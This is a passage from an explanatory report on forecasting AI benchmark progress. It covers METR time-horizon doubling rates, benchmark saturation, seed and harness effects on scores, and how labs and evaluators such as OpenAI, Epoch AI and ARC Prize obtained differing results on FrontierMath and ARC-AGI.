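METR's first estimates, published in March 2025, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its estimates in January 2026 using more tasks. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

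| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The two growth rates soon lead to very different forecasts. By November 2026, the best public models had reached a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A year of growth at the old rate would raise that to about 89 hours, or just over two working weeks, while the new rate would raise it to about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the old rate and 100-fold at the new one.

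The November estimate implies slower progress than January's estimate for models since 2024, but we can't conclude that progress slowed, because METR had since added harder tasks and corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people have little effect on the growth rate of time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change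 them by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, for example if METR had given its longest tasks to unusually fast people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

Time horizons have grown at similar rates in several other fields, from very different starting points. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated doubling times of two to six months for science questions, contest mathematics and programming. On tasks where a model operated a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, so a forecaster can't assume that a growth rate from software applies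 everywhere.

### Forecasting from a trend that bends

METR's original trend, extended from March 2025, implied a horizon of about six hours by November 2026, but the best models reached up to 27 hours. At the original rate, models would not have reached that level until early 2028, about 15 months later than they did. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks had changed. Still, the original trend correctly implied that horizons would grow several-fold but greatly underestimated the growth.

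A change of slope is also hard to notice while it is happening. Six months after the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, the new trend is about 1.8 times as high as the old one. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so that model could have fitted either trend. After a year, the trends differ by a factor of three, which is easier to see. Comparing models helps somewhat, because they attempt the same tasks and errors in task length partly cancel. A forecaster may still need most of a year and several new models to be confident that the slope has changed.

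METR's long record can't be used to predict when growth will slow, either. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

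Knowing why the slope changed can help more than fitting another curve. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, especially programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's measures rely heavily on those subjects, and the organization warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

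This explanation also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, argues that growth will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all compute. While that share is small, a developer can increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than its total compute budget, but eventually the two must grow together. Nobody could have inferred this from the scores alone, because faster growth looks the same at first whether its cause lasts or soon runs out.

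There may have been another break in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined unreleased models and internal evidence at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main conclusion that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

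The evidence for this second break is difficult to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope only 1.63 times the earlier one. Distinguishing a jump from a steeper slope matters for forecasts because a one-off jump that puts Anthropic six months ahead of the old trend leaves it six months ahead a year later, whereas a steeper slope keeps widening the gap.

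Epoch AI can use the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to test for accelerations in its index. The test searches for a single date at which the slope changed, but Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

A trend whose slope changes is still useful over short periods. If the horizon is 27 hours today, the two growth rates in METR's record imply about 36 and 48 hours in three months, a small difference compared with the error bars. For longer forecasts, the uncertainty about the slope is larger than the uncertainty about today's horizon, and reporting only how well the trend fits past data makes the forecast seem far more precise than it is.

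### The best score for a given amount of compute

A forecaster can also track how well models perform over time with a fixed amount of training compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. Most were openly released, post-trained models. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of models should fall below at each level of pre-training compute. The curve estimates what a good developer can achieve without depending on the single luckiest result.

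One study split models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve relating compute to the best attainable score in one period, and tested it on the next. The curve remained accurate on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, the best scores for a given amount of compute kept rising. Those on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, also changed, though less. For 10^24 FLOP of compute, the final curves give attainable scores of about 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 83% on IFEval.

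Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Models with only pre-training scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and on IFEval. Better post-training could therefore raise the best mathematics scores a great deal without more pre-training compute, but it had less room to raise scores on MMLU-Pro.

Zhang and colleagues called a curve stable if the share of new models below it stayed within two points of 98%, so a curve that was far too high, with every new model below it, would still count as stable. They also used a measure that penalizes distance from the curve, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed its target share by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single number that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped modestly by this measure.

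The researchers also tested only the range of compute that both periods shared, to avoid extrapolating. The tests therefore show that someone could predict the best scores of next quarter's models if those models used familiar amounts of compute, but not what a model trained with ten times more compute than any before it would score.

David Owen of Epoch AI studied that harder problem in 2024, using published results from BIG-bench. When he extrapolated to models with about ten times more compute, his predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard had an average error of about 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-bench tasks, the average error was about 18 points, which is too large for most uses, although Owen still found these tasks more predictable than chance. As in the small-to-large experiments, errors on separate tasks partly cancelled in the average score.

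### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

A benchmark's score record stops being useful once the benchmark saturates. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how many of 60 commonly used text benchmarks had saturated. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top scores are close to the highest that seems possible. If the top models have indistinguishable scores below that level, they call the benchmark stagnant, since a better kind of model might still pull ahead.

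Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}$$

S equals 1 if all the top models have the same score, and it falls towards zero as the gap grows. Normally m would be the number of test items n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n by default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to stop the largest from dominating the results.

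This choice can change a test's rating from high saturation to low. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92% on a test of 400 items. By default, the formula treats the test as if it had 20 items. The uncertainty in the gap is then 7.8 percentage points, so R is 0.39 and the index is about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. If the formula uses all 400 items, the uncertainty is 1.7 points, R is 1.72 and the index is about 0.05, which counts as low. The threshold for high saturation, an index of 0.7, corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 points with 20 items and about one point with 400.

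With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Counting all items left the ranking much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. Ranking benchmarks by saturation is therefore reasonable, but the figure of 29 depends heavily on the default setting. The index also does not check whether scores are near a ceiling, so some of the 29 might be stagnant by the paper's own definition.

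Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger tests were less saturated, but part of this follows from the formula, because more items reduce the uncertainty and so give the same gap more weight. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to make saturation less likely, which is surprising because models can learn published questions from their training text. But only four of the benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily find no difference. Secrecy also does not stop models from getting better at the task, so even a private test should saturate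 eventually.

A benchmark's ceiling can be well below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, many of the problems models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. A forecaster who set the ceiling at 100% would mistake those faulty tests for room to improve.

### How ceilings and new tasks change the record

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but the test suite can run out of tasks long enough to measure it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. It failed too rarely on long tasks for METR to locate the task length at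 which it would fail half the time.

A simplified calculation shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose the longest tasks in a test all take 12 hours, a model solves 70% of them, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. The model's 50% time horizon is then about 32 hours, longer than any task in the test. With 19 tasks, the success rate has a standard error of about ten points. A success rate of 60% would put the horizon at 19 hours, and 80% would put it at 60 hours. A difference of about four solved tasks could therefore change the estimate by a factor of three, even if the slope of the curve were known exactly.

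The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. That range equals about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about two years if they double every seven months. METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the 228-task suite. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

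METR needs harder tasks to continue the series, but adding them changes what the series measures. In its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, increasing the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The revision narrowed the error bars for the best models. It also shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023.

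METR's new tasks made measured progress faster because they lowered the time horizon estimate for an older model and raised it for a newer one. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Over the roughly 29 months between the two releases, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks, doubling every 6.2 months. On the new tasks it grew 61-fold for the same two models, doubling every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them.

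The times for long tasks are also less reliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Across the whole suite, experts estimated 29% of task times, according to Nguyen and Fithian. If experts systematically overestimate how long the hardest tasks take, recent models will seem to have improved faster than they did, because those tasks mostly affect recent models' horizons.

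Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon will still make sense for tasks that take weeks. Unlike debugging a single failing test, a month-long project can often be split into smaller parts for several people to work on. If an agent can do each part and another can coordinate them, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for projects of almost any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from an unwritten understanding of the whole. But if long projects can be even partly split up, a rise from 100 to 200 hours may require a very different improvement from a rise from one hour to two.

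### Time horizons and real work

A longer horizon on METR's tasks does not necessarily mean an agent can do equally long tasks in an ordinary job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the result. The people METR timed were also new to each task. An employee who knows the project would often finish sooner, so METR suggests treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test checks it.

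Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and in companies' internal work is very large. He compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The OpenAI figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes. Naam also says that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

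He estimated his benchmark figures from ECI scores because METR had not measured all of these models, and an error in that conversion would change both ratios. The ratios also depend on the choice of 80%. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of around two to four hours. That is about 7 to 13 times shorter than the 27 hours METR found for the best public models, which is still a large gap but much smaller than a factor of 33.

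The gap would be wider at 80% if failure in real work often had little to do with a task's length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Some real tasks may also be impossible to complete as described, an objection Naam says he received. If 15% of tasks were impossible at every length, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's suite contains few impossible tasks, since people have completed most of the tasks in it.

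OpenAI's figures also give less support to the claim that real-world progress is slow. Its agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, as in the earlier example, the agents' horizon doubled about 1.7 times in seven months, or once every four months. The 0.6 is an assumption, and OpenAI's researchers may have handed over different kinds of tasks in October. But the figures could fit a trend in real work that starts much lower than METR's and rises about as fast.

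Tasks that depend on judgment could be a more serious limit. METR included several in its November 2026 update, summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for such tasks because no program can quickly check whether an answer is good.

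These results cover a single point in time, and METR has no long series of scores on such tasks from which to estimate a growth rate. The score of zero on test design could also hide real improvement, as any score of zero can. A forecaster can extend the software trend for some months with reasonable confidence, but has no comparable trend for work whose results people have to judge.

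## How results depend on the run, the laboratory and the evaluator

Each point in a public record of benchmark scores usually comes from one training run at one laboratory, tested in one way. A second run of the same experiment might have scored differently, and so might the same model if another evaluator had tested it. These differences can be large enough to create or hide a jump in a trend.

### Identical runs with different seeds

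The random seed is a number that sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training text. Researchers who fit scaling laws usually train only one model of each size, which is reasonable for loss because the seed hardly affects it. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the seed can determine whether a small model learns a skill at all.

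Researchers trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, to see whether the models had learned a procedure that also works on longer sums. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 12 and, separately, the width of each layer. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As size increased, the share of successful models and the average score across all models rose gradually, while the most common score jumped.

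Suppose that models of five sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and that a model scores 90% if it learns the skill and 5% if it doesn't. Averaged over many training runs, the score rises by 17 points from each size to the next. Someone who trains only one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a flat line with a single upward jump, which could come at any of four places, and a 41% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as the models grow.

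In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another. They trained 250 models of each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. One series of models showed a sharp jump, while another, with the same data and settings, improved almost in a straight line. Over some range of widths, wider models did worse on average because fewer of them succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving. The same effect might explain some of the tasks on which larger language models seem to get worse.

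The researchers also trained models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setup. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler, wrong one. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, because they applied neither consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most applied the correct rule and scored 100%, but some applied the wrong one and scored 0%.

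Training a full-sized language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started from a finished model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, each with different random weights in the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some copies stayed near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level when practice questions made up 10% of the mixture.

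Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a copy that scored near zero was failing to give valid answers. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a copy had relearned the answer format, and reveals little about its knowledge of law or chemistry. This still matters for forecasting, because format errors can lower a published score.

These results weaken the claim that jumps come from the choice of metric. Zhao and colleagues rescored the sums by the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained. They also remained under ordinary loss on the grammar and MMLU questions. With 5% practice questions, separate groups appeared in the loss but not in accuracy, because nearly every copy scored close to zero. The loss on the training text had a single peak, as expected from scaling laws.

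The results are also evidence against the idea that an ability appears at a fixed model size. In the addition task, successful models appeared suddenly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most models did not succeed until they were larger. The probability of learning the skill changed gradually with size, even though each model either learned it or did not.

We don't know how often this happens in the largest models. These networks were tiny, and two of the tasks tested longer sequences than the models had trained on. Zhao and colleagues expect success to become the usual outcome as models grow, so the seed should matter most for skills only just within reach. For such a skill, forecasting the average score would be misleading. If a large run has an even chance of scoring 5% or 90%, the average is 47.5%, a score almost no run would get.

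### The same benchmark in two laboratories

Two teams can also get different trends because they set up their experiments differently. Lourie and colleagues, who found that only 39% of tasks scaled predictably, also examined ten tasks that two earlier teams had both used. To put the results on the same axis, they measured every model's loss on the same web text collection, C4. For one team, this meant testing 200 saved checkpoints from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

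Lourie and colleagues found that the two teams' results followed different trends on three of the ten tasks. The clearest case was CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions on which one team got a clean curve and the other an irregular one. MMLU scores improved for both teams, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter differed a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's scores showed no visible trend because its models all had similar losses, while the other team tested a wider range of models and found a trend.

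BoolQ is the least worrying of the three, since a forecaster can see that the range of losses is too narrow and test more models. The problem with CommonsenseQA is harder to guard against, because a forecaster could not have seen from the clean curve that the trend depended on the setup. The two setups differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered. But most of the shared tasks showed no such conflict, so a change of setup does not usually change the kind of trend.

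Even the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models did. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code, the C4 models did so at the higher loss, although the test scores were unchanged. A forecaster who converts loss into a score therefore has to measure every model's loss on the same text, and even then the conversion may not hold for models trained on other data.

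### OpenAI's o3 on two benchmarks

Evaluators can get very different scores for models that share a name. FrontierMath, managed by Epoch AI, is a collection of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours. When OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of just over 25%, whereas earlier models had scored less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI measured a score of about 10% in its own test, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

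Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for gaps between OpenAI's results and Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, let the model think for longer, or used different problems. OpenAI's result came from a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points, which is about four standard errors with that many problems.

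The change in problems cannot explain the whole gap either, provided the larger set still contained the original 180. If o3 had solved a quarter of those 180 (45 problems) and none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored about 16% on the larger set.

Thinking time probably explains much of the rest of the gap. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's first score. Epoch AI later gave 18.7% as its highest score for the released o3, almost twice its first score and within two standard errors of OpenAI's 25%.

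The results on ARC-AGI are easier to compare because its owner, the nonprofit ARC Prize, ran the tests both times on the same set of 100 private puzzles:

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |

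ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview version of o3 used about 172 times as much computation for its higher score as for its lower one. The extra computation added 12 points and raised the estimated cost of each puzzle from $26 to $4,560. Moving from low to medium reasoning also added 12 points to the released version's score.

The cheaper preview run of o3 scored 23 points higher than the released model at medium reasoning. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, with less computation available for each answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) adds that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and added image processing. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI can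 tell how many of the 23 points came from the training.

Missing answers make the comparison worse at the highest setting. The released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles at high reasoning, and 82% of those answers were correct. Its score would be 30% if the missing answers were counted as wrong and 93% if they were counted as correct. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back. It also found that answers returned earlier were more often correct, so the 37 puzzles were not a fair sample.

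The jumps announced in December were therefore real, but they overstated the improvement in the model that people could use. GPT-4o had scored 5% on ARC-AGI in 2024, and the released o3 still scored far higher. Across the two benchmarks, the released model showed between a third and three quarters of the announced improvement, depending on which scores are compared.

### One model, two harnesses

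The same problem arose in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two harnesses, which are the programs that connect the model to the test. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's system for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations.

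| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With o3, several things had changed at once. Here the model and the benchmark were the same, and the harness alone changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. More reasoning helped a great deal in the standard harness, apart from an odd dip at the low setting, but hardly at all with OpenAI's system. A forecaster therefore can't add a fixed number of points for a better harness or for more thinking time, because the effect of each depends on the other.

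ARC Prize argues that both scores are useful. The score from the standard harness lets readers compare models under identical conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. But a forecast that a model would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 would be right by one score and, judging by Astra alone, wrong by the other. OpenAI reported the 99.9% figure on its launch page.

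In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of that page and found that several other scores had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run.

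The FrontierMath changes amount to only a few problems. Tier 4 had 41 private problems by then, so the three scores for Fable 5.1 correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. A score of 83% on 41 problems has a standard error of about six percentage points. Someone who saw only one of the three scores could easily have misjudged how far ahead Astra was, at 97.6%.

OpenAI also states on its page that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting. Taking the maximum makes a score slightly too high even if every test is honest. Suppose a model has the same true ability at six settings, and results vary by about three points from run to run. The best of the six results will be almost four points too high on average. This bias doesn't distort a trend line if every laboratory picks its best result in the same way, but it does if some report one run and others report the best of many.

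### Attempts, errors and access to the questions

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two tests of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems, one through the ChatGPT website and one through Epoch AI's usual software. The model solved six problems (13%) in each test. It solved only four of them both times, so it solved eight (17%) across the two tests.

Extra attempts can raise a benchmark score only so far. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and pooled the results with those of many other models. It concluded that the models of that time could solve fewer than 70% of the problems, even after counting every problem that any of them had ever solved and allowing for further attempts. A pooled figure like this gives forecasters a rough idea of how far better elicitation could raise scores without a new model.

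Technical faults can lower a score. Grok 4 scored 2% when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, but 8 of the 48 problems ran into connection errors, and Epoch AI generally counted those as wrong. The questions can also be faulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 135 problems across the whole benchmark and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. Joining old and new scores in one trend line would make that rise look like AI progress.

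A more serious suspicion about FrontierMath was that OpenAI had an unfair advantage. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI keeps some problems or their solutions from OpenAI to check for an advantage.

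Later OpenAI models show little sign of an advantage from OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it could not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar result for Tier 4, with 25% on the visible problems and 55% on the others. On the easier levels, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, at 52% against 42%, but the difference was not statistically significant. These checks came a year or more after the o3 announcement, so they can't rule out an advantage for o3.

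### Who tests a model, and who publishes

A benchmark score becomes known only after a laboratory has tried a method, paid for the computation, tested the model and published the result. In late 2024, OpenAI did all of this within about a month of FrontierMath's release, and the best known score rose from 2% to the 24% that Epoch AI lists for o3. If OpenAI had withheld the result until it released the model the following April, the best known score at the end of 2024 would probably still have been around 2%. Forecasts for December 31 would then have been judged against a much lower score, even though the technology was the same.

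The record score on a benchmark can also be too low because some models haven't been tested. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning research problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The record at the end of 2025 was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten it, but nobody had evaluated them on RE-Bench.

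The record also covered only five of the seven problems, and the choice of problems could change the same model's score substantially. The estimated maximum score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across the seven problems and averages 1.82. The best possible average is 1.54 if a test omits the two problems with the highest maximums and 2.03 if it omits the two with the lowest.

The public record is a lower bound on what the best models could do on a test if the published scores are honest, which they may not always be. Forlini writes that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the company had "fudged" results for its Llama 4 model. Reports had accused Meta of testing an internal version instead of the one it released, and Meta denied this. Besides model performance, a forecaster has to predict how laboratories and evaluators will behave, and a score curve contains little information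 about their behavior.

### The best of several laboratories

It is easier to forecast whether any laboratory will reach a milestone than whether a particular one will. Suppose that five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of reaching it this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. A single laboratory's choices matter much less to this forecast, because another may succeed if it fails.

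The same reasoning applies to scores. If five laboratories have the same expected score and each result has an independent standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the five scores will have a standard deviation of only about 7 points and will be, on average, about 12 points above the expected score. A forecaster who predicts a typical laboratory's result will therefore underestimate the record.

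Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of overall capability had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, even though the lead changed hands. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later. The confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, so the level of the best score that spring is much clearer than which model held it.

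Laboratories' chances of reaching a milestone are correlated, because they read the same papers, hire from each other and buy similar chips. Suppose the milestone requires a new method with a 40% chance of working this year, and each of five laboratories has a 75% chance of success if it works and none if it doesn't. Each laboratory then has a 30% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40%, compared with 83% if their results were independent. Adding more laboratories would hardly raise the 40%, because they would all depend on the same method.

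Shared methods let rivals catch up quickly once one laboratory has shown that something works. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. By December 20, about three months later, Google and the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek had released similar reasoning models, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in his live commentary on the o3 announcement.

Matching a particular score can take longer, and how long depends on whose measurement is used. Epoch AI measured a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10% on FrontierMath, so Google matched Epoch AI's first result for the released version of OpenAI's o3 within two months. OpenAI's own figure was higher, at 25%, and Google had passed it by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%.

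Laboratories' models can also have similar overall scores but very different scores on one test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* compares that model, released in December 2025, with the models Google and Anthropic had released in November. All three were within three points on the overall index, a gap of less than three months of progress at the usual rate. But on the revised FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.2 scored 32% and Anthropic's model only 5%. About half a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 88%. Forecasting Anthropic's score alone would have been very difficult, while a forecast of the best score from any laboratory would at least have started from 32%.

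Even the best score across all laboratories can jump. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of 1.5% around the beginning of June 2026. Three months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. The two scores are not quite comparable, because ARC Prize limited spending on the Opus 4.8 test to about $10,000 and Astra's run cost $26,000, but spending alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. ARC Prize also observed that leading models tend either to understand how a game works and then play it about as efficiently as people, or to make no progress.

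Having more laboratories helps a forecaster most on tests where several of them already score well above zero using somewhat different methods. When every laboratory scores near zero, they may all lack the same skill, and a forecast based on five laboratories is then only slightly less open to surprise than a forecast based on one.

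## How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of benchmark scores and later compared them with the results. Most of the forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 were too low, some by a wide margin. Forecasts for 2025 came much closer. In 2026, scores again rose faster than nearly everyone had expected.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

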